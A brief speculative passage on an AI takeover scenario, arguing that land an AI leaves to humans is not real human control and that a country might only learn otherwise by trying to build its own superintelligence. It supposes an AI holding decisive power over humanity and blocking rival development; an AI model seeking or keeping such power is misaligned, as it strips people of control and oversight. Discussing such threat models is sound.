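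Land that an AI leaves to humans by choice is not a pocket of human control, even if the people there hold elections and never see a robot, because they could not keep it if the AI decided to take it.

People living on land that an AI has chosen to leave alone might not know that this is why they still control it. A country left alone for thirty years might credit its air defences, when the AI had never wanted the land. The country would be most likely to find out by trying something the AI wanted to prevent, such as building a superintelligence of its own.
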